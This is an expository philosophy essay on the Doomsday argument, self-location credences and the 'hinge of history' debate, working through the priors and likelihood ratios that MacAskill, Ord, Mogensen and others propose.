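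Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, gives the opposite account of when chances should guide us. In his example, there is an even chance that 100 billion or 100 quadrillion people will ever live, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth. The larger total is a million times the smaller, so SSA would make you almost certain of the smaller one. Thomas says your credence in each total should still be 1/2 after you learn your rank.

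Thomas's reason is that people who use the Principal Principle ordinarily know who they are and when they exist. Someone watching a coin toss knows a great deal about their own place in the world and can still give heads a probability of 1/2. If the principle applied only to people with no idea who they were, it would hardly ever apply. Thomas therefore proposes that your credence should match the chance once your evidence picks out exactly one person and time in each possible world that fits it. He calls such evidence fully self-locating.

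For people with less information, he derives a more general rule:

credence in a hypothesis = its chance × (expected number of people in your position if it is true ÷ expected number overall)

In his example, this gives the same numbers as SIA. You are extremely confident in the larger population until you learn your rank, and then your confidence drops to 1/2. But Thomas doesn't have to treat your existence as evidence. He accepts that your confidence before learning your rank would seem ridiculous, and replies that you would have been in a ridiculous position, with almost no idea of who or when you were.

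He adds that our evidence can be fully self-locating even if we know our birth rank only roughly. Everyone now alive knows they live before any future catastrophe that would separate a short history from a long one, so they have already ruled out the later ranks that exist only in the long history. Learning their exact rank should therefore have little or no effect on their estimate. This is a more precise version of the reply that an ordinary estimate already takes birth rank into account.

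The same disagreement arises on a smaller scale for Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Thomas says that if she learns after waking that it is Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she knows when it is, just as she did on Sunday night. If she started at 1/2 on waking and updated by Bayes' rule, she would move to 2/3. Lewis defended that answer by calling her knowledge of the day inadmissible. Thomas finds this hard to justify independently, since her position on Monday is much the same as on Sunday, when everyone agrees that the coin's chance should guide her.

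I think Thomas's argument is stronger. He applies one rule to coin tosses, Joe's device and the end of humanity, whereas defenders of SSA have to treat one's position as decisive for a few chances but irrelevant to most. They can reply that SSA implies this, since most coin tosses don't affect how many people will live. That reply is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already has a strong reason to accept SSA.

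Thomas's account has its own drawback. A large enough universe may contain distant people whose lives and surroundings are indistinguishable from yours. Suppose two populations are equally likely, and the larger consists of a million widely separated copies of the smaller. You couldn't observe anything that would tell you which copy you were in, so his general rule would make you a million times more confident of the larger population than of the smaller. Thomas accepts this conclusion, but points out that ordinary coin tosses would still have a probability of 1/2, provided that the expected number of your copies didn't depend on how the coin landed.

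His argument also relies on known chances, and nobody knows the chance that humanity will survive the next thousand years. He suggests that the argument may still apply, depending on what people mean when they call two futures equally likely. If they are judging as people who know roughly when they live, as we usually do, they have already taken their position into account. If they are trying to judge as if they had no idea when they live, the Doomsday shift can follow, but it is unclear why anyone should trust their judgement about such a strange situation. Leslie's 5% appears to be an estimate of the first kind, because he based it on the dangers facing people in his own time. A defender of SSA would answer that adding up those dangers doesn't involve considering how improbable his place in history was.

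### Outcomes that are already settled

In *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, Leslie accepted that the argument is weaker if the world is indeterministic, because there may then be no settled fact about how many people will ever live. This concession would avoid some of the strangest results, though the argument could still give us reason not to think that a long future was "as good as determined". In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008), he went further and allowed that the argument may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in such a world. He had already written in *Risking human extinction* (1999) that humanity may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries, despite the argument.

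On this view, Joe can keep believing quantum physics, at least approximately, because nothing has yet determined the digit. According to Bostrom, Leslie rejected the serpent's advice to Eve for the same reason, but Bostrom himself doesn't think determinism matters here.

The concession helps much less with the asteroid. Its course may be practically settled by the time astronomers see it, even if they can't measure it well enough to know whether it will hit. The point is clearer in another of Bostrom's stories, in which Adam shuffles a pack of cards in the morning. Later, without looking at the cards, he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless the top card is the queen of spades. If a child would again lead to two billion people, SSA gives odds of about 20 million to 1 that the top card is the queen. The card was already in place when they made their plan, so indeterminism gives them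 no reason to doubt those odds.

Schwarz's *Reasoning about doom* describes a similar case with higher stakes. Humanity has built a device that will kill everyone if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure that people survive among the planets for millions of years if it is odd. Nobody has yet been able to measure that digit. Before taking birth rank into account, it seems reasonable to consider the two outcomes equally likely. If survival would mean 200 trillion people instead of 60 billion, SSA makes it 99.97% likely that the digit is even. A defender of SSA can't be accused of contradicting an objective chance, since none is involved, but it is very hard to believe that anyone could learn a digit of a physical constant in this way.

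Leslie's concession would also make the right answer depend on when the outcome is settled. Suppose the engineers could connect the device either to the unknown digit or to a quantum event tomorrow that has a 1/2 chance of each result. To the extent that indeterminism weakens the argument, they should be more optimistic about the quantum event, although they know equally little about how either would turn out.

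Schwarz devised his case because he thinks the usual presentations of the Doomsday argument have more obvious faults. They often begin with two equally likely totals, although many others are possible, and they ignore most of what we know. If a colony of bacteria had doubled every hour for several days, you would expect it to keep growing for at least a little longer. Similarly, he argues, the past growth of the human population favours larger totals, while our knowledge that growth can't continue at that rate favours smaller ones. He finds it very hard to say how this evidence adds up.

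These are good reasons not to start from even odds, but they change the ordinary estimate, not the birth-rank factor. A reader on Schwarz's blog objected that the unknown digit was too specific, because arguments from our place in history are more plausible when many different causes could end humanity. Under SSA, however, the factor depends only on the total number of people in each scenario, whether the outcome depends on one digit or a thousand separate dangers.

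Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, dismisses the argument altogether because of the number of possible totals. If every total is equally likely initially, then after accounting for birth rank, a total between 10^11 and 10^12 is as probable as one between 10^17 and 10^18. Lampton concludes that we learn nothing from our birth rank except that totals below it are impossible. But the higher range contains a million times as many totals, so it was initially a million times more probable. The two ranges end up equally probable only because accounting for birth rank raised the probability of the lower range, relative to the higher, by a factor of a million.

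Because of the unknown digit, critics can dispute only the factor itself. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* does this by reversing the argument, so that you know how many people will be born after you but not how many came before. For example, suppose that 60 billion will come after you, and that historical records make 60 billion and 60 trillion earlier people equally likely. SSA would favour the shorter past by about 500 to 1. The uncertainty about the past involves neither chance nor the future, yet it seems wrong to revise a historical estimate so much without new records.

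Adlam (2024) objects more generally, in *Against Self-Location*, that reason never requires any particular credence about which person you are among those who exist in a given world. Giving everyone equal weight isn't neutral, she argues, because equal weighting can give different answers depending on how one describes the possibilities, as in Bertrand's paradox. From a practical point of view, she thinks, such credences reflect a person's goals. This provides a better basis for Northcott's idea that the astronomers' figure should prevail, because anyone who accepts the measurements has to accept their 0.5, but on Adlam's view nobody has to accept the factor of 167.

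Bradley's defence needs a weaker assumption than that you are equally likely to have any birth rank. He points out that in a world that contains either one or two people, learning that you are the first favours the smaller population as long as you gave a nonzero probability to being the second. For larger populations, it is enough that any given rank becomes less probable as the total grows. This can preserve the direction of the Doomsday shift, but not its size. If you gave yourself only a 1% chance of being the second of two people, finding that you were the first would raise the probability of the smaller population from 50% to just 50.3%. Bradley thinks it plausible that anyone who denies even this weaker condition is irrational, but admits that he doesn't know how to defend that claim.

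## How much evidence it takes to believe our time is unusual

Under SSA, if m of the n people who will ever live have some trait, your prior probability of having it is m/n. William MacAskill uses this rule to argue against the idea that we live at the most influential time in history. The dispute that followed is a good test of how far evidence can overcome a self-sampling prior, because the prior is extremely low and many people find the evidence for the idea convincing.

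The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live "during the hinge of history". *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) describes two views that would support this. The first is that technology has made extinction unusually likely for a few centuries, after which humanity will be safe. The second is that people will soon invent something, most likely artificial intelligence, that lets whoever controls it fix their values for all later generations. MacAskill measures the influence of a time by how much good a person could expect to do then by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them. If some later time will be more influential, people who care about the distant future have a reason to save resources for that time.

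### A prior of one in n

MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, proposed that if civilisation lasts n centuries, the prior probability that ours is the most influential is 1/n. People who reject the Doomsday argument, as MacAskill does, can accept this, because SSA and SIA disagree about how probable each value of n is, and here n is given.

His first estimate started from a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, or 10 billion centuries. The expected number of centuries is then at least a million, which gives a prior of 1 in a million. He raised this to 1 in 100,000 by counting only the first tenth of civilisation's history, since later people have fewer successors to influence. The 2020 paper counts people instead. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability that you are among the million most influential is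 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles even 0.1% of the stars in our galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion people, which would lower the prior to 1 in 10^18. The table shows how much evidence would raise each prior to 10%.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 13 |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 million | 23 |
| 1 in 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 57 |

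MacAskill doubts that the arguments for the hinge provide nearly this much evidence. A randomised trial that only just reaches statistical significance gives a likelihood ratio of about 3, and statisticians conventionally call a ratio of 100 "decisive". The hinge arguments are informal, mostly concern events that haven't happened, and have had few outside critics.

He reached a similar limit with a different argument in 2019. We would almost certainly see signs of being at the hinge if we were there, and would have about a 1% chance of seeing them if we were not. That 1% would mean that one of the last hundred centuries looked like the hinge to those living in it. The signs are then about 100 times more likely if we are at the hinge, which is enough to raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. He considers 1% conservative, because the Reformation, the rise of several religions and both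 world wars could have seemed decisive at the time. The Chinese statesman Li Si told his ruler that their chance to unify the country was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

MacAskill considers the hinge claim fishy as well as improbable, because a mistake would easily explain why people believe it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that our reasoning is bad enough to make almost any century look like the hinge. If the prior probability that our century is the hinge is 1 in 100,000, such a mistake is about 1,000 times more probable than our century really being the hinge.

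### The facts that moved him

Even so, MacAskill ended up with a probability of 0.1% to 1% that this is the most influential century, though he called the range "very made-up and very unstable". Most of the increase came from three facts about our situation:

- We live very early, if civilisation has a long future, and earlier generations can shape the values of later ones.
- We live on one planet. A single disaster could reach everyone, people can communicate almost instantly, and any given amount of resources is a large share of the total.
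- The economy is growing unusually fast. At only 2% a year, 10,000 years of growth would multiply it to 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy, so growth must slow down.

Fast growth matters because it brings new technologies in quick succession, and one of them could be decisive. MacAskill argues that if you think there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, you should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within a particular span of about 10,000 years that includes us. Each of the hundred centuries in that span would get 0.1% if the 10% were divided evenly. But he thinks we may stay on one planet for thousands of years more, so these facts do little to favour our own century over the next few.

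One critic asked why these three facts should count for so much. Going from 1 in 100 million to 0.1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. If the arguments about particular dangers contribute a factor of less than 100, the three facts must contribute a factor of more than 1,000, although the case for them is also informal. The critic added that everyone who worries about extinction already knows that we live on one planet. Their ordinary estimate therefore includes that fact, and it is misleading to compare the evidence for a particular danger with a prior that leaves it out.

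MacAskill's second argument is meant to work whatever the prior. He says influence has risen over time because knowledge has. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms and had no idea how long humanity might last. We should likewise expect our successors to know far more than we do, and so to be more influential. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that this argument implies that our time is more influential than every earlier one, a claim that also has a low prior under SSA. Over the 2,000 centuries so far, that prior would be 1 in 2,000. MacAskill evidently thinks an informal comparison with the past can supply the 11 bits of evidence needed to offset it.

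Mogensen also points out that the value of investing may have risen as fast as the value of spending. If so, the trend gives no reason to save.

### Priors that favour early times

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the post's conclusion depends mostly on its uniform prior, and that this prior is the wrong choice. He thinks the prior should decline with distance when a range has no known end. A declining prior also suits this case because extinction or a permanent fixing of values can happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one.

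If no such event has happened in 2,000 centuries, Laplace's rule gives a 0.05% chance of one this century and Jeffreys's rule gives 0.025%, the same as for extinction. Ord argued for counting people instead of centuries. About one in twenty people who have ever lived is alive now, so by this count the coming century is roughly a twentieth of history instead of a two-thousandth. This raises the prior to 5% or 2.5%, and ordinary evidence could easily take it above 10%.

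MacAskill answered that the same rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person would be 50% confident of being the strongest person ever to live, even if they knew that billions would follow. If there were only three people, their chances of being the strongest would be 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to 3/4, although one of them has to be the strongest. Ord replied that he would use the rule only when an early event prevents later ones, or when nobody knows how many people will follow. This is a good answer, because the missing quarter is the probability that the event never happens to any of the three, which makes sense for a catastrophe but not for a superlative.

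Ord's prior is therefore about whether a decisive event happens this century, while MacAskill's is about how our century ranks. The two claims are connected, because a century in which humanity died out would probably rank very high. Ord objected that the uniform prior lets someone almost rule out extinction in the next century without examining any dangers, and compared this to the presumptuous philosopher.

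Ord admitted that his prior has a weakness. Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without a decisive event. MacAskill suggested that the absence of such an event is strong evidence for a prior on which they are rare. If you count by people, with about 20 units of history so far, Laplace's prior alone gives a 4.5% chance of the event in the next unit. If you instead give half your weight to Laplace's prior and half to the hypothesis that the event never happens, the chance drops to 0.2%, which is within MacAskill's range. However, a past without such events is weak evidence about dangers that have only just appeared.

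In his 2020 paper, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. He agrees that early people are more likely to be influential, but treats this as evidence rather than as part of the prior. That choice alone doesn't change the result, which depends on how strongly being early favours being influential.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks that living early in history very strongly favours living in the most influential century. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, and ten billion of them live in the most influential century, the prior probability of living in that century is 1 in 100 trillion. But the prior probability of being among the first 100 billion people is only 1 in 10 trillion, and anyone who expects such a long future already believes that they are. Most of the improbability therefore comes from being early, and also living in the most influential century is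 only about ten times more improbable. An early century is also a likely candidate for the most influential one, because a small population is easy to wipe out, while no single disaster could reach people spread across many stars.

Shlegeris concludes that if we find our position too improbable to accept, we should doubt that we are early and infer that either the future is short or we are in something like a simulation of an early period. Neither possibility implies that people who really do live early lack influence. He also objected that MacAskill's original wording implied an extinction risk of about one in a billion per century, assuming that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting 10 billion centuries and that every century is equally dangerous. MacAskill later edited the post to make the prior conditional on the length of civilisation, and Shlegeris accepts that this removes the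 objection.

### The average of 1/N

The original figure of 1 in a million contained a separate mistake. MacAskill worked out the expected number of centuries and divided 1 by it. William Kiely pointed out in the comments on the 2019 post that one should instead work out the prior for each possible length and then average those priors. Mogensen later derived the same result from SSA. If N is the total and E stands for an expected value, then:

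prior = E(1/N) = sum over n of (1/n) × probability that N = n

This can be far larger than 1/E(N). For example, suppose humanity has a 10% chance of lasting 2,010 centuries in all and a 90% chance of lasting 10 million.

1. The expected number of centuries is about 9 million, so 1/E(N) is about 1 in 9 million.
2. The short future contributes 10% × 1/2,010 to the correct average, or about 5 in 100,000.
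3. The long future contributes 90% × 1/10,000,000, or about 9 in 100 million.
4. The correct prior is the sum of the two contributions, about 5 in 100,000. This is about 450 times the first figure.

Kiely gave a simple check for priors that compare this century only with later ones. If humanity ends this century, no later century can be more influential, so the prior can't be lower than the chance of extinction this century. In one of his models, that chance is 10%, and humanity otherwise lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. The correct prior is 10.09%, while dividing 1 by the expected length gives only 0.11%. He also noted that if each of 10 billion possible centuries gets a prior of 1 in a million, the priors add up to 10,000 instead of 1.

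MacAskill conceded the point and said that he should have used the harmonic mean of the possible totals, which is 1/E(1/N). He then restricted the question to long futures, arguing that being influential matters much more if a vast number of people follow. Kiely objected that some futures are short only because people did not prevent a disaster when they could have, and that those people's choices mattered enormously.

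Mogensen argues that the restriction departs from Parfit's idea of the hinge, which is a time when our survival is in doubt. On MacAskill's definition, if we knew that we were at the hinge, we would also know that humanity had a vast future, so preventing extinction this century would have no urgency. Mogensen considers requiring only that the *expected* future population be vast, but then the prior is much higher. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the prior probability that you are among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000, more than 10^13 times MacAskill's lowest figure.

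Correct averaging is less reassuring if you hope that we are both influential and early in a long history. In the example above, 99.8% of the prior probability that ours is the most influential century comes from the short future. So if you became convinced that it is, and knew nothing else about our position, SSA would raise the probability of the short future from 10% to 99.8%.

### Doomsday Redux

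Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, develops this into an argument that he calls Doomsday Redux. He counts a person as important if some action open to them would, on their evidence, be expected to make a great difference to the total value of history. They don't have to succeed, or even try. The argument has four premises:

1. You should reason as SSA requires.
2. We live in a period of unusually high extinction risk, which will end either in extinction or in a very long period of safety.
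3. People alive in this period can affect which of the two happens, so they are exceptionally important.
4. The number of people this important is the same either way, because nobody who lives later will have as much at stake.

Suppose either 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live, and ten billion of them are as important as we are. They make up 10% of the smaller total but 0.01% of the larger. Under SSA, being one of them favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, the same factor that birth rank gives for these totals. The better the evidence that we are important, the more of this shift we have to accept.

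Mogensen nevertheless rejects the original argument. He thinks you always know "I am here now" before you know your birth rank. Exactly one person occupies this place and time whichever total is correct, so under SSA, knowing that you are that person favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. SIA cancels this shift. "I am here now" also implies that you were born before everyone who exists only in the longer history, so learning your birth rank doesn't shift the odds further. However, "I am here now" doesn't imply that you are important, so Mogensen counts your importance as new evidence, which shifts the odds again. SIA can't cancel this second shift because it has already cancelled the first.

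This step seems to be a mistake, because one fact can make another irrelevant without implying it. Mogensen assumes that the ten billion important people are among the first 100 billion in both histories. Once you know that you are one of the first 100 billion, your probability of being important is 10% whichever total is correct. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and learning that you are important doesn't shift the probabilities a second time. Someone who accepts SSA and has already updated on their birth rank would likewise count the same evidence twice if they also updated on being important.

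The argument does work if the important people could have lived at any point in a long history. An early person would then have a 10% chance of being important if 100 billion people ever live, but only a 0.01% chance if 100 trillion do. Learning that you were important would favour the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, even if you had already applied SIA and updated on your birth rank. This is the case under MacAskill's uniform prior, so a person who starts with it and then finds overwhelming evidence that our time is decisive should become much more pessimistic about how long humanity will last. Ord and Shlegeris largely avoid this because they expect decisive events to come early.

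Mogensen looks for a way to accept the argument without expecting extinction. The risk might never fall, in which case people in every century would be about as important as we are. But if it stayed at 15% per century, humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting 450 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 3,000. The risk could also fall and then rise again when the stars burn out. That would make our level of danger fairly typical, but our importance would still be exceptional, because people living then would have far less of the future left to save.

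He leans towards resolving the problem by supposing that we are almost powerless. Institutions may be so complicated and slow that nothing you or I do changes the chance of extinction, in which case we are no more important than the dinosaurs that saw the asteroid coming. He doesn't claim to know whether this is right, or whether it would make preventing extinction a lower priority. The claim is also more plausible for one person acting alone than for a government with nuclear weapons, whose decisions could plainly matter.

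### Priors too small for a lifetime of evidence

If 10^60 people will ever live, the prior probability of being among the ten billion most influential is 10^−50. Reaching even odds takes about 166 bits of evidence. In principle this isn't much. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, about 5,700 tosses would provide that much evidence that it has this bias rather than being fair.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the founder of LessWrong, has discussed a prior of exactly this size. He distinguishes it from priors that nobody could overcome. A person's senses take in a few megabits per second at most, or roughly 10^16 bits over an 80-year life, so no one could overcome a prior that requires more bits than that, however clear the evidence. One example comes from a rule he names after the economist Robin Hanson, which lowers the prior in proportion to the number of lives a person could affect.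 If that number were a tower of powers of 3 with trillions of levels, even the count of bits needed would be too large to write down. Another example is a prior that penalises slow computer programs so heavily that no amount of data could convince its user of quantum mechanics.

Another participant in the discussion replied that 166 independent bits is a lot of evidence to expect from a new argument. If there is a one in a billion chance that you are deluded in a way that would produce exactly the same experiences, the likelihood ratio can't exceed about a billion, or 30 bits. That would raise a prior of 10^−50 to only 10^−41. Xu's example of learning someone's name needed 24 bits, which is just within this limit.

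Yudkowsky accepts that once you allow for madness and error, no evidence can overcome a prior of 10^−50. But he thinks you must also allow for error in the prior, because someone who can't be trusted to a billion to one about what they see can't be trusted to 10^50 to one about the rule that produced the prior.

Mixing priors greatly reduces the evidence needed. If we give an early-weighted prior such as Ord's 5% only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the right one, the combined prior is at least 5 in 100,000. Bringing that to even odds takes about 14 bits of evidence, instead of the 166 needed under the uniform prior alone. The 10^−50 figure is an obstacle only to someone who is almost completely certain of the uniform prior. Ord made the same point about mixing priors, and MacAskill agreed that if we are unsure which prior to use, models that give weight to our unusual position will outweigh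 his own.
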